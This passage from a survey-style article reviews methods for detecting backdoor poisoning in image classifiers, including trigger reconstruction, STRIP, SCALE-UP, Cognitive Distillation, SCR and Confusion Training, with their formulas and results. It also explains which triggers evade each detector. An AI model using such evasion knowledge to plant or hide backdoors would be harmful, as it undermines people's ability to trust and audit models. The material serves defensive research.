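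The search usually finds *some* pattern for every pair of classes, even in a clean model, so the defender has to decide whether any of these patterns is suspiciously small. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each pattern's length, $r_{st}=1/\|v_{st}\|_2$, which is large for small patterns. With ten classes there are 90 pairs. For each possible target class $c$, they set aside the nine values with that target and fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the other 81. They then calculate how likely it is that the largest of nine values from this distribution would be at least as large as the one they observed:

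$$p_c=1-G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K-1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $G_c(r)$ is the probability that the fitted distribution gives a value of at most $r$. Picking the smallest of ten such probabilities would produce too many false alarms, so they correct for it:

$$p=1-\big(1-\min_c p_c\big)^K.$$

They report an attack if $p$ is below 0.05, which for ten classes requires the smallest $p_c$ to be below about 0.005. The class with the smallest $p_c$ is the suspected target. The defender takes the smallest pattern leading to that class, subtracts it from every image with that label, and deletes the images whose predictions change.

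This test uses the other classes as a baseline for normal behaviour. An attacker who planted backdoors targeting many classes would make small patterns look normal, and Xiang and colleagues tested only attacks with a single target.

### Detection and cleansing results

The CIFAR-10 experiments tested 18 attacks, combining each of six patterns with one, three or nine source classes. Two of the patterns covered the whole image but changed pixel values by at most 3/255. The other four changed only a few pixels, but by much more. Each attack used between 500 and 600 poisoned images and, without a defence, succeeded between 86.1% and 99.9% of the time.

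The defence detected all 18 attacks and identified the correct target class with both a wide and a compact version of the proxy network. It caught between 83.0% and 100% of the poisoned images. The false positive rate ranged from 0 to 20.9%, but Xiang and colleagues calculate it only over clean images of the target class, so the worst case wrongly removed about 1,045 of 5,000 images, or 2% of the whole training set. After they retrained on the remaining images, the attack success rate was at most 4.9% and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

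Activation clustering, tested for comparison, splits a class into two groups by the network's internal features and deletes the smaller group. Even when given the target class, it caught only 23.0% of the images from nine source classes that carried a faint chessboard pattern in the compact network, and the backdoor still worked 98.2% of the time after retraining. The poisoned images did not form a separate group in that network. Pattern removal caught 98.3% of the same images.

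The defence also worked on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, with one attack on each. On the traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square that made a model classify stop signs and other warning signs as a 120 km/h speed limit. Across the four datasets, true positive rates ranged from 93.5% to 99.7% and false positive rates from 1.4% to 5.8%. After retraining, each attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

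Cleaning can depend on the subtraction term in the objective. Xiang and colleagues repeated the search without it, looking only for a small pattern that moves source images to the target class. For the chessboard trigger with one source class, the share of poisoned images caught fell from 94.8% to zero. A patch of the chessboard was enough to activate the backdoor, so the search found only that patch, and subtracting it left most of the trigger in the poisoned images. For a small L-shaped trigger, the simpler search found the whole shape and caught 96.0% of the poisoned images.

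Even the full search recovers only the part of the trigger that the model responds to, which may be less than the attacker planted. One trigger altered four pixels, but the search found only one. Adding that pixel alone activated the backdoor 99.0% of the time, so the backdoor evidently did not depend on the other three.

Pattern removal also depends on the image underneath the trigger. The label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam studied puts no trigger in the training images, so a defender has nothing to subtract. In a clean-label attack like that of Turner and colleagues, removing the patch from a poisoned image of an airplane leaves an image of an airplane, so the prediction may well stay the same. A defender might detect either backdoor in the model and still be unable to find the samples that caused it. Xiang and colleagues did not test either kind of attack.

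### Triggers that show up in adversarial examples

A person can sometimes see signs of a trigger in a poisoned model's adversarial examples. This is difficult with an ordinary network because the perturbations look like noise, but perturbations of robust models tend to look like something a person would recognise. Sun and colleagues therefore make the suspicious model more robust without retraining it. They put a denoiser in front of the model, feed it many noisy copies of each image, and use the most common prediction. They then compute large perturbations that make this "robustified" model fail.

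For models with a patch backdoor, the resulting images contained dense spots, mostly in the trigger's colours. Such spots were much less common for a clean model. The colours didn't match when the trigger was random noise, and a black-and-white trigger on pictures of pandas left no obvious coloured spots.

Sun and colleagues then cropped the suspicious spots, or copied their colour, to make new triggers. On a five-class ImageNet model whose original trigger worked 72.6% of the time, their best substitute worked 89.2% of the time, while randomly cropped patches worked 11.0% of the time. This puts users of a backdoored model at risk from people other than the original attacker, who can exploit it too. The substitutes often looked nothing like the original trigger, which is a problem for data cleaning because subtracting a substitute from a poisoned image wouldn't remove the real trigger.

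The method relies on human judgement, so Sun and colleagues tested it on 15 people with a computer science background who did not know about backdoor attacks. Each person sorted 50 models into clean and poisoned. Those who saw adversarial examples of the robustified models were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for those who saw maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction. These figures are rough because each group had only five people. The method is also limited to patch triggers, and Sun and colleagues left out models with triggers such as photo filters.

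### Detecting a poisoned model

Xiang and colleagues do sample detection, which identifies training samples to delete so that the defender can retrain without them. Sun and colleagues do model detection, which tests whether a finished model has a backdoor. Model detection is useful to someone who has downloaded a model and never saw its training data. They can reject the model or try to repair it, but can't find out which samples caused the problem.

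In 2024, Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend*, proposed a model detector that doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It relies on the observation that poisoned models are more easily fooled by adversarial examples in general, which fits with the earlier finding that backdoors shrink the regions belonging to clean samples. The defender trains a reference model on a small reserved clean set, about 2% of the size of the original training data. The defender then attacks the reference model with stronger and stronger perturbations until it gets almost everything wrong, and gives the same perturbed images to the suspicious model. The score is the relative loss of accuracy,

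$$S=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 27% scores 0.7, and one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% scores 0.5. Fares and Nandakumar found that a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked.

They compared this detector, A2D, with two that reconstruct triggers. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign all inputs to one class, and FeatureRE does a similar search with constraints on the network's internal features. The table shows how often each detector was right about whether a CIFAR-10 model was poisoned. A detector that called every model clean would be right 50% of the time.

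| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed pattern | 74% | 88% | 93% |
| Image-sized pattern, blended in | 66% | 90% | 86.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Visible pattern, different for each image | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Clean-label, on hard-to-classify images | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Clean-label, faint wave | 90% | 55% | 100% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 50% | 60% | 100% |

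Trigger reconstruction does badly on several clean-label and sample-specific attacks, but not all, and the pattern isn't consistent. For the invisible sample-specific trigger in the last row, Neural Cleanse was right 95% of the time on traffic signs. Fares and Nandakumar kept the same settings across datasets, which may have hurt the methods they compared with A2D. Their attackers also poisoned 5% to 50% of the training data, far more than the roughly 1% in Xiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks, so models with less poison may be harder for A2D to detect.

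The two approaches can work together. Fares and Nandakumar took nine poisoned models that A2D had flagged but Neural Cleanse had passed as clean. They used the most suspicious pattern that Neural Cleanse had found in each model to make it unlearn its backdoor. The attack success rate dropped from over 90% to under 10%, and clean accuracy fell by about 10%. Neural Cleanse had therefore found patterns good enough to repair the models, even though its test had failed to identify those patterns as abnormal.

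### Large triggers and triggers that change

The search for a small pattern should become less reliable as the trigger gets stronger. Xiang and colleagues tested this by strengthening the chessboard pattern. They still detected every attack and identified the right class, but the share of poisoned images they caught fell from 97.2% at 3/255 to 82.5% at 7/255 and 71.3% at 9/255, where a person can see the grid. At 9/255, about 170 of the 600 poisoned images would stay in the training set. That might be enough to plant the backdoor again, but they don't report retraining a model in this test.

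Triggers that differ from image to image are a more basic problem, because there may be no single pattern to subtract. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) therefore examines one image at a time. Its method, TRIM, makes plain alterations to the image and needs only the model's predictions. TRIM divides the image into regions and skips any that cover more than about a quarter of it, since these probably show the main object. It then replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible content. If the prediction changes, the region may contain a trigger. Finally, TRIM replaces all the suspicious regions together and classifies the result.

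Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. For a trigger made of several scattered parts, the success rate fell from 88.2% to 2.0%. Triggers that depend on the input remained the hardest to counter, with a success rate that fell from 98.1% to 16.3%.

The evidence on large triggers is weaker than the title suggests. Most of the triggers in the main comparison measured 3 × 3 pixels, and the "larger" ones measured 7 × 7, which is less than 5% of a 32 × 32 image. A pattern spread over the whole image would be hard to paint over without destroying the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy clean inputs to a deployed model, not training data. A defender could try the same method on training images, using a proxy model that has learnt the backdoor, and delete those whose prediction changes when a small region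 is painted over. But TRIM wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of clean inputs in their tests, a high rate when poison is rare.

### Semantic backdoors

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural feature or a kind of image that doesn't belong to the task, rather than an added pattern. For example, a model trained to recognise animals and vehicles might also learn to call pictures of fruit "horse". *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) tested K-Arm, a detector that searches for the smallest trigger and flags the model if that trigger is small enough. Its score was the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. K-Arm scored 0.36 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0 on models trained on ten ImageNet classes, probably because there was no small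 trigger to find.

Their own method assumes that a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training company and wants to know whether the company added a backdoor. The authority chooses the training data, so it has a clean copy. It trains 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors of its own. It then measures how far the company's model is from the clean ones by comparing their outputs on a set of test images, and uses the 28 models to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

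The authority can use ordinary test images or generate them from the suspicious model. To generate them, it searches for realistic images that the model confidently puts in a class but that look unlike the known members of that class. For a model with the fruit backdoor, this search produced fruit-like pictures for "horse". Ordinary test images worked as well or better against simple attacks, with a perfect score on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The generated images helped when the company tried to hide the backdoor. On a mixed set of hidden and unhidden backdoors, they scored 0.72, compared with 0.48 for ordinary test images and 0 for K-Arm. However, they scored only 0.07 on a face recognition task.

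This is progress on detecting backdoored models, but it doesn't help a developer whose own training data are in doubt, because the method needs a clean copy of the data. It also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its cut-off as long as the test stays secret. A developer who saw fruit-like pictures for "horse" could look for fruit among the training images with that label, but Berta and colleagues did not try this.

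### Natural weaknesses and the cost of searching

Clean models also have perturbations that work on many images, and a defender could mistake one for a trigger. Xiang and colleagues computed a faint pattern designed to push frogs towards "deer" in a clean model. A second clean model classified 10.1% of test frogs as deer when the pattern was added. When an attacker used the same pattern in 500 poisoned training images, the figure rose to 92.2%. $\pi$ has to be high because if the search stopped at 10%, a small natural perturbation would pass for a trigger. At 95%, natural perturbations and triggers are easy to tell apart, and in this example the defence caught 96.4% of the poisoned images.

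Xiang and colleagues ran their test on 28 models trained on clean data and got one false alarm, about what one would expect with a threshold of 0.05. In Sun and colleagues' tests, patches that people made from robustified models fooled poisoned models 97% of the time and clean ones 6% of the time. Semantic backdoors are harder to distinguish from the behaviour of clean models. Berta and colleagues found that clean models readily assign unrelated images to some classes. They avoided the most extreme of these natural cases when they built their attacks, so their scores don't show how well the method separates a planted backdoor from a strong natural one.

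The number of class pairs limits the search to fairly small problems. On CIFAR-10, searching all 90 pairs took Xiang and colleagues 2,775 seconds on average, or about 31 seconds per pair, which is not much less than the 3,060 seconds needed to train the wide network. At the same speed, a dataset with 100 classes would take three and a half days, and one with 1,000 classes would take almost a year. Searching once per target class, as Neural Cleanse does, would take about nine hours for 1,000 classes. But that search looks for a pattern that moves images from every other class into the target class, so it could miss a backdoor that works on only one of them.

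## Predictions that do not change when the input does

A defender who can't reconstruct a single trigger can instead alter each training sample and check whether the model's prediction changes.

The check depends on a backdoored model having to learn two rules. Most of the training set fits one rule, which maps pictures of dogs to "dog" and pictures of airplanes to "airplane". A patched picture of a dog labelled "airplane" breaks that rule, so the model fits it by learning a second rule, which maps the patch to "airplane". A sample $(x,y)$ like this is an inconsistent mapping, meaning that $g(x)\neq y$, where $g$ is the rule that explains the rest of the data.

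The defender doesn't have $g$, only a trained model $f$ that has fitted both rules and so labels both the patched dog and a clean airplane "airplane". To tell them apart, the defender can either keep the model and vary the input, or keep the data and vary the training, for example by adding deliberately mislabelled samples. Varying the input takes only one trained model. If an alteration spoils most of the picture but leaves the patch intact, the prediction for the clean airplane should change, while the patched dog should still be classified as "airplane".

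Accidental labelling errors are also inconsistent mappings, but a model's predictions on the ones it has memorised tend to flip easily, so a prediction that resists change suggests a backdoor rather than an ordinary mistake. The clean-label airplanes of Turner and colleagues are a borderline case because their labels look correct to a person, but the test can still catch them if the model has learnt to rely on the patch.

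### Blending, brightening and adding noise

The simplest probes alter the input without any optimisation. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) superimposed other images on the one under test. When they blended a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model's predictions varied widely. When they added a small white square, the trigger for "7", to the same 8, the model predicted "7" for every blend.

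Their score is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. For $N$ blended copies $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $K$ classes, it is

$$H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(x_n)\log_2 p_i(x_n),$$

where $p_i(x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$ for copy $n$. A prediction spread evenly over four classes has an entropy of 2 bits. If the model instead gives one class 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, the first term contributes about 0.04 and the other three about 0.07 each, for a total of about 0.24 bits. Low entropy is suspicious, because the model has remained sure of its answer while the picture changed.

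The formula averages the entropy of the model's predictions for each copy but never compares those predictions. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 for one copy and "cat" 0.97 for the next. The average entropy is still 0.24 bits, even though the prediction has changed. Averaging the two sets of probabilities before calculating the entropy would give about 1.14 bits. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the model's predictions for clean images uncertain, which it usually does.

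To set a threshold, the defender computes the score for trusted images, fits a bell curve to the results and picks the score below which, say, 1% of clean images should fall. At that setting, Gao and colleagues missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of their tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of digits with the white square. They designed the method to screen inputs to a deployed model and assumed the defender would never see the poisoned training data. Later researchers applied it to training sets as well.

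Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer triggers can defeat the method. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, and on ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.475 for WaNet and 0.498 for ISSBA, no better than guessing.

Their own method multiplies all pixel values by a constant, which brightens the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and anything that goes over 1 is cut back to 1. For a set of multipliers $S$, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the scaled prediction consistency is

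$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf 1\big[f(n\cdot x)=f(x)\big].$$

An image whose predicted label stays the same under four of the five multipliers scores 0.8, and a high score is suspicious. The defender needs the predicted labels but no probabilities or clean data. SCALE-UP's detection score was 0.918 on WaNet and 0.945 on ISSBA, and it averaged 0.928 over six attacks, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. Guo and colleagues proved that a simplified model keeps predicting the attacker's class for scaled images as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers usually poison far fewer samples, so the support for the method is mostly empirical.

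A more recent version goes back to random noise. Rajabi and colleagues had measured how much noise it takes to flip a prediction. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, instead measure how far the probabilities move under a fixed amount:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_i\big|p_i(x)-p_i(x+\epsilon_j)\big|,$$

where each $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh draw of noise. If a clean image has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and one noisy copy gets 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, that copy contributes 0.30. A poisoned image tends to score close to zero, since the trigger keeps its probabilities almost fixed.

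The main advance by Lin and colleagues is to set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits the false positive rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A defender with 99 trusted samples and a target of 5% would flag anything that scores no higher than the fifth-lowest trusted sample. A new clean sample is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the bottom five. This assumes that clean training samples score like trusted ones. They may not, because the proxy model has already been fitted to the training samples and may give steadier predictions for them, which would push the false positive rate above the target. Lin and colleagues train the proxy only briefly, which probably reduces this problem.

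### Optimising a mask

Brightening often fails because pixel values are capped at 1. Suppose a trigger consists of two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplied by 3, they become 0.6 and 1, but multiplied by 5, they both become 1 and the pattern disappears. A dark object with values of 0.05 and 0.08 still has visible contrast at 11 times the brightness, where the values are 0.55 and 0.88. A poisoned image can therefore get a low score and a clean one a high score.

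In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) used scaled prediction consistency to clean training sets and found that it missed poisoned images and flagged clean ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 56.9% of CIFAR-10 images with a small patch and 12.7% of those with a faint picture blended in, and it wrongly flagged about 18% of clean images in both cases. In one example, the blended picture had almost disappeared at seven times the brightness.

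They therefore learn a mask $m$, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that should keep the effective part of the trigger and hide the rest of the image. Before brightening an image, they subtract a small constant $\tau$ from its pixels, so that the trigger takes longer to reach the upper limit, and then multiply by the mask. Each multiplier now contributes +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes:

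$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\phi_n(x),\qquad \phi_n(x)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } f\big(n\,(x-\tau)\odot m\big)=f(x)\\-1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They use the 11 multipliers from 2 to 12. An image that keeps its prediction under eight of them scores $(8-3)/11$, or about 0.45, and one that keeps it under five scores about −0.09.

Finding the mask requires knowing which samples are poisoned, and finding the poisoned samples requires the mask, so the method alternates between the two. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the defender currently considers sample $i$ poisoned and 0 if not. The joint problem is

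$$\min_{w}\sum_i(1-w_i)\,\ell\big(x_i;m^*(w)\big),$$

where $m^*(w)$ is a small mask under which brightening changes the model's output as little as possible for the samples with $w_i=1$. With the mask fixed, any sample with a positive score adds to the total unless $w_i=1$, so the best choice is to flag exactly the samples that score above zero. This is why the method needs neither clean data nor a hand-picked threshold.

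The probe is optimised to preserve the model's output, so it isn't an adversarial example. The table shows AUROC from Pal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 training sets. The share of poisoned data is 10% in every row except the last, where it is 0.3%.

| Trigger | STRIP | Plain brightening | Brightening with a learnt mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.9996 | 0.832 | 0.951 |
| Picture blended in | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.953 |
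| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.896 | 0.726 | 0.933 |
| Change of visual style (DFST) | 0.768 | 0.352 | 0.575 |
| Blended picture, built so that poisoned samples do not form a separate group (0.3%) | 0.138 | 0.331 | 0.905 |

STRIP does better than the more elaborate method on several attacks, although it needs clean images. It scores 0.896 on WaNet here, but scored 0.475 in Guo and colleagues' experiments. How researchers set up an attack evidently affects a detector's score a great deal, so a single score against a named attack means little.

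The threshold of zero also wrongly flags between 10% and 16% of clean images on CIFAR-10. In the last row of the table, the attacker poisoned about 150 images. The method caught 90.4% of them, or about 136, but also flagged 12% of the clean images, or about 6,000. On the two larger image sets, it flagged at most 0.6% of clean images, but the few poisoned images it missed could be enough to restore the backdoor. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it caught 93.5% of the images poisoned with a blended picture, but after retraining on the remaining images, the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time. With 10% of the data poisoned, the missed 6.5% is about 0.65% of the whole training set, which is more than some attackers poison in the first place.

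### The smallest part that preserves the prediction

Pal and colleagues use one mask for the whole dataset. Cognitive Distillation, from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, optimises a separate mask for each image. It looks for the smallest part of the image that leaves the model's output unchanged:

$$\min_m\;\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,\text{TV}(m),\qquad \tilde x=x\odot m+(1-m)\odot\delta .$$

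Here $f$ gives the model's raw class scores or its internal features. The first term keeps the output the same, the second makes the mask small, and the third makes it smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. A random colour $\delta$, redrawn at every step, fills the hidden parts. If the defender filled them with black, the search wouldn't test whether black pixels in the original mattered.

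The suspicion score is the sum of the mask's values, $\|m\|_1$, which lies between 0 and 1,024 for a 32 × 32 image. If preserving the prediction for an airplane requires most of its outline, the sum might be 300. If preserving the prediction for a patched dog requires only the patch, the sum might be 15. The defender flags images whose sums are well below the mean or median.

Huang and colleagues tested Cognitive Distillation on 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Its average AUROC on the training sets was 96.45%, compared with 84.62% for the best of five other detectors and 78.61% for STRIP. No method was best in every test. For example, on CIFAR-10 with a small patch, STRIP reached 97.89% and Cognitive Distillation 94.03%. Running a search for each image also takes much more computation than classifying a few brightened copies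 of it.

### Clean samples with one strong feature

Some clean images need little of their content to keep their predicted class, although all these methods assume that clean images need much of it. A zebra's stripes, for example, may show through almost any blend, and the model may need only a few of them to predict "zebra". Such an image has low entropy, high consistency and a small mask even though it is not poisoned.

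Huang and colleagues found this in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, when they trained a classifier for each of 40 facial attributes and took the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest masks. To see which attributes were unusually common there, they computed

$$s=\frac{P_{\text{selected}}-P_{\text{all}}}{\max(P_{\text{all}},\,1-P_{\text{all}})},$$

where the two $P$s are the shares of selected photographs and of all photographs with the attribute. If 15% of all the photographs showed blond hair but 83% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.8. For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup scored highest. Nobody planted these associations, but the classifier uses them as shortcuts in much the same way as it would use a trigger. A filter that deleted these photographs would remove clean data, though a developer might well want to know about the shortcut. Huang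 and colleagues suggest inspecting images with small masks even when there is no attack.

Whole classes can also be unusually stable. Guo and colleagues found that clean images from some classes kept their predictions under brightening far more often than those from other classes. Using 100 clean images per class to correct for this raised their method's average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933, so the problem seems small on a balanced dataset.

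The problem becomes severe when one class dominates the training data. Lin and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on versions of MNIST in which zeros outnumbered each of the other digits, and the attacker relabelled patched images of other digits as zeros. When there were twice as many zeros as any other digit, SCALE-UP caught 98.9% of the poisoned images and flagged 17.5% of the clean ones. At ten to one, it flagged 56.8% of clean images, and at a hundred to one, 84.3%. Zeros make up about 92% of the images at a hundred to one, so SCALE-UP was probably flagging most of them. A model trained mostly on one class may predict that class for almost any washed-out image, so its predictions for clean images of that class would also stay the same. At two hundred to one, SCALE-UP flagged almost no images, poisoned or clean.

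Lin and colleagues report that their own score separates clean from poisoned samples across a range of imbalances, because it measures the change in probability for each sample. But they assume a single trigger and target class, and they need a clean calibration set from the same distribution as the training data.

### Triggers that cover the image and triggers that break

Eight of the attacks that Huang and colleagues examined closely use triggers that cover the whole image. The masks for their poisoned images were still small and scattered, even though such triggers seem like the hardest case for a method that looks for small patterns. The network had apparently learnt only the easiest part of each trigger. To check, they kept the parts of the trigger under the mask, about 40% of the image, restored the original pixels elsewhere, and trained new models on these altered images. The full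 triggers still activated the backdoor almost as often as before, and slightly more often for three of the attacks.

Blending can also detect a trigger of this size. Gao and colleagues overlaid a faint Hello Kitty cartoon on entire CIFAR-10 images, and STRIP separated triggered from clean images without error. But the margin was narrow, with a highest entropy of 0.0024 for triggered images and a lowest of 0.0035 for clean ones. With a small patch, the highest for triggered images was less than 0.00000001 and the lowest for clean ones was 0.029.

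Whether the trigger survives the alteration matters more than its size. A trigger that changes the visual style, such as a photo filter, affects colours and textures throughout the image, and superimposing another photograph disrupts them. In Huang and colleagues' tests on three triggers based on style or smooth image-wide patterns, STRIP's AUROC was between 51.6% and 58.5%, while Cognitive Distillation's was between 89.0% and 98.1%. Brightening has the same weakness with triggers that vanish when pixels reach their maximum value.

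Some backdoors depend on the image's class as well as the trigger. Gao and colleagues trained a model in which the trigger turned seven source classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time, but ships only 19.7% and trucks only 12.4% of the time. Blending a triggered image of a dog with another photograph may obscure the dog, so the backdoor no longer responds reliably. The entropies of clean and triggered images still followed different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender with no examples of triggered images probably could not use the difference.

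Whether poisoned or clean pictures give more consistent results can depend on what the defender changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that locate many objects in one picture in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. Poisoned pictures gave more consistent results than clean ones when the background changed, but less consistent results when the new material was in the focus of the picture. Their detector uses both observations. With text, the defender would replace words instead of pixels, and with captioned images, the defender could remove words from the caption.

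### Comparing each sample with trusted ones

The defender can avoid choosing an alteration by leaving the input unchanged and measuring how much of it clean samples can explain. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network's internal features. The comparison is not an adversarial attack and involves no attempt to change or preserve a prediction.

They first train a proxy model on the suspicious data, so that its features reflect any backdoor. They then take 30 trusted images from each class. For a training image with features $h$ and a given label, they mix the features $h^r_j$ of the trusted images with that label to get as close to $h$ as possible:

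$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|h-\sum_j\alpha_j h^r_j\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_j\ge 0,\;\sum_j\alpha_j=1 .$$

The last term discourages relying on a single trusted image. Whatever the best mixture fails to reproduce is the residual, $r=h-\sum_j\alpha_jh^r_j$.

Suppose two trusted airplanes have features $(4,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0)$, and ignore the last term. A clean airplane at $(3,1,0)$ is three parts of the first and one part of the second, so its residual is zero. An equal mixture best matches a patched dog labelled "airplane" at $(2,2,3)$, leaving a residual of $(0,0,3)$. An unusual but clean airplane at $(6,-2,0)$ also has a large residual, $(2,-2,0)$, with a length of 2.8.

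The size of the residual alone therefore can't separate the patched dog from the unusual airplane, but its direction can if the attacker has poisoned many images in the same way, because their residuals then point the same way. Within each class, Yang and colleagues fit two overlapping groups to the residuals, one centred on zero and one on a shared shift $u$. They examine a class further only if its shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes. They then score each image in that class by how far its residual extends along $u$. In the example, the patched dog scores 3 and the unusual airplane 0. They set the threshold using the trusted images, each reconstructed from the others.

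Yang and colleagues tested the method against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Some of the attacks were clean-label. The average true positive rate was 99.71% on CIFAR-10, 99.87% on CIFAR-100 and 99.81% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. The best of eight other detectors had an average true positive rate between 69% and 87%, depending on the dataset, but the comparison did not include STRIP, SCALE-UP or Cognitive Distillation. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1%. The method removed nothing from clean datasets.

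The low false positive rates depend heavily on identifying the target class. When Yang and colleagues filtered every class instead, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. If the method normally filters only the target class, 0.43% of CIFAR-100 is roughly 200 clean images from a class of 500, and 0.23% of Tiny ImageNet is about 230 from a class of 500. The retrained models' accuracy reflects this. Compared with deleting only the poisoned images, overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, but accuracy on the target class was 3.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 points lower on Tiny ImageNet.

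The method assumes a single target class because, like the method of Xiang and colleagues, it uses the other classes as a baseline. It also needs a lot of trusted data. Thirty images per class is only 300 for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Detection got worse with very few trusted images per class, because they no longer covered the normal variety within the class.

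## Training on deliberately mislabelled examples to expose poison

A defender can also change how a model trains to expose an inconsistent mapping, which is a sample whose label breaks the rule that explains the rest of the data. The defender tries to stop a proxy model from learning the ordinary rule, then checks which samples the model still fits. These should include a patched dog image labelled "airplane", because the patch alone is enough to predict the label.

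In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) expose poison by training a proxy model on trusted images with random wrong labels, a method they call Confusion Training. In BadLabel, by contrast, an attacker chooses each wrong label by optimisation.

### Waiting for a difference or creating one

Most detectors of poisoned samples train a model in the usual way and then look for a difference between its responses to clean and poisoned samples. Activation clustering, for example, needs the poisoned samples in a class to form a separate group, which depends largely on the attack. The groups are harder to tell apart when the attacker poisons 0.1% of the data instead of 1%. Attackers can also make the groups overlap by adding cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the model can't rely on the trigger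 alone. Even with the same attack, the groups can look different on another dataset or in another network.

Qi and colleagues point out that attackers lose control once they have handed over the data, while the defender can train the proxy in whatever way helps detection. It doesn't matter if the proxy becomes inaccurate, since nobody will deploy it. They write the advantage as

$$\max_{\xi,\,A}\ \text{TPR}(\xi,A)\;\ge\;\max_{\xi}\ \text{TPR}(\xi,A_0),$$

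where $\xi$ is the rule for flagging samples, $A$ is the way the defender trains the proxy, $A_0$ is ordinary training, and both sides have the same cap on the false positive rate. This has to be true, because ordinary training is one of the options on the left. It gives no help in finding a better option, and a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't compute either maximum. The case for intervening therefore depends on whether a particular intervention works.

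### How Confusion Training works

The defender needs the suspicious training set and a reserved clean set, which had 2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. Each round has five steps:

1. Train the proxy on the suspicious data in the ordinary way, so that it learns both the ordinary rule and any backdoor.
2. Draw one batch from the suspicious data, with the labels it came with, and a "confusion batch" from the reserved clean set. Give each image in the confusion batch a random label other than its correct one.
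3. Take one gradient step on a weighted average of the two batches' losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 6,000 times, drawing new random labels each time.
5. Rank the whole suspicious set by loss and keep the samples with the lowest losses for the next round.

The weighted average is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,L_{\text{suspect}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,L_{\text{confusion}}(\theta).$$

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so the confusion batch gets 95% of the weight and the suspicious batch 5%.

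The random labels have to keep changing, because the network could memorise fixed ones along with every label in the suspicious set, and all the suspicious samples would then look fitted. Excluding the correct label pushes the proxy's accuracy on clean images below chance, which reduces false positives. The proxy from step 1 is usually right about clean images, so the defender uses its predictions as the correct labels instead of labelling the reserved clean set by hand.

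The first round keeps half of the samples, and later rounds keep 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100 of the original number. If an attacker has poisoned 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, poison makes up 0.3% of the data at first, and 30% if all 150 reach the final 500. The last round therefore trains the proxy far more on the trigger than on the ordinary rule. Each ranking covers the full suspicious set, so a poisoned sample dropped in one round can return in the next.

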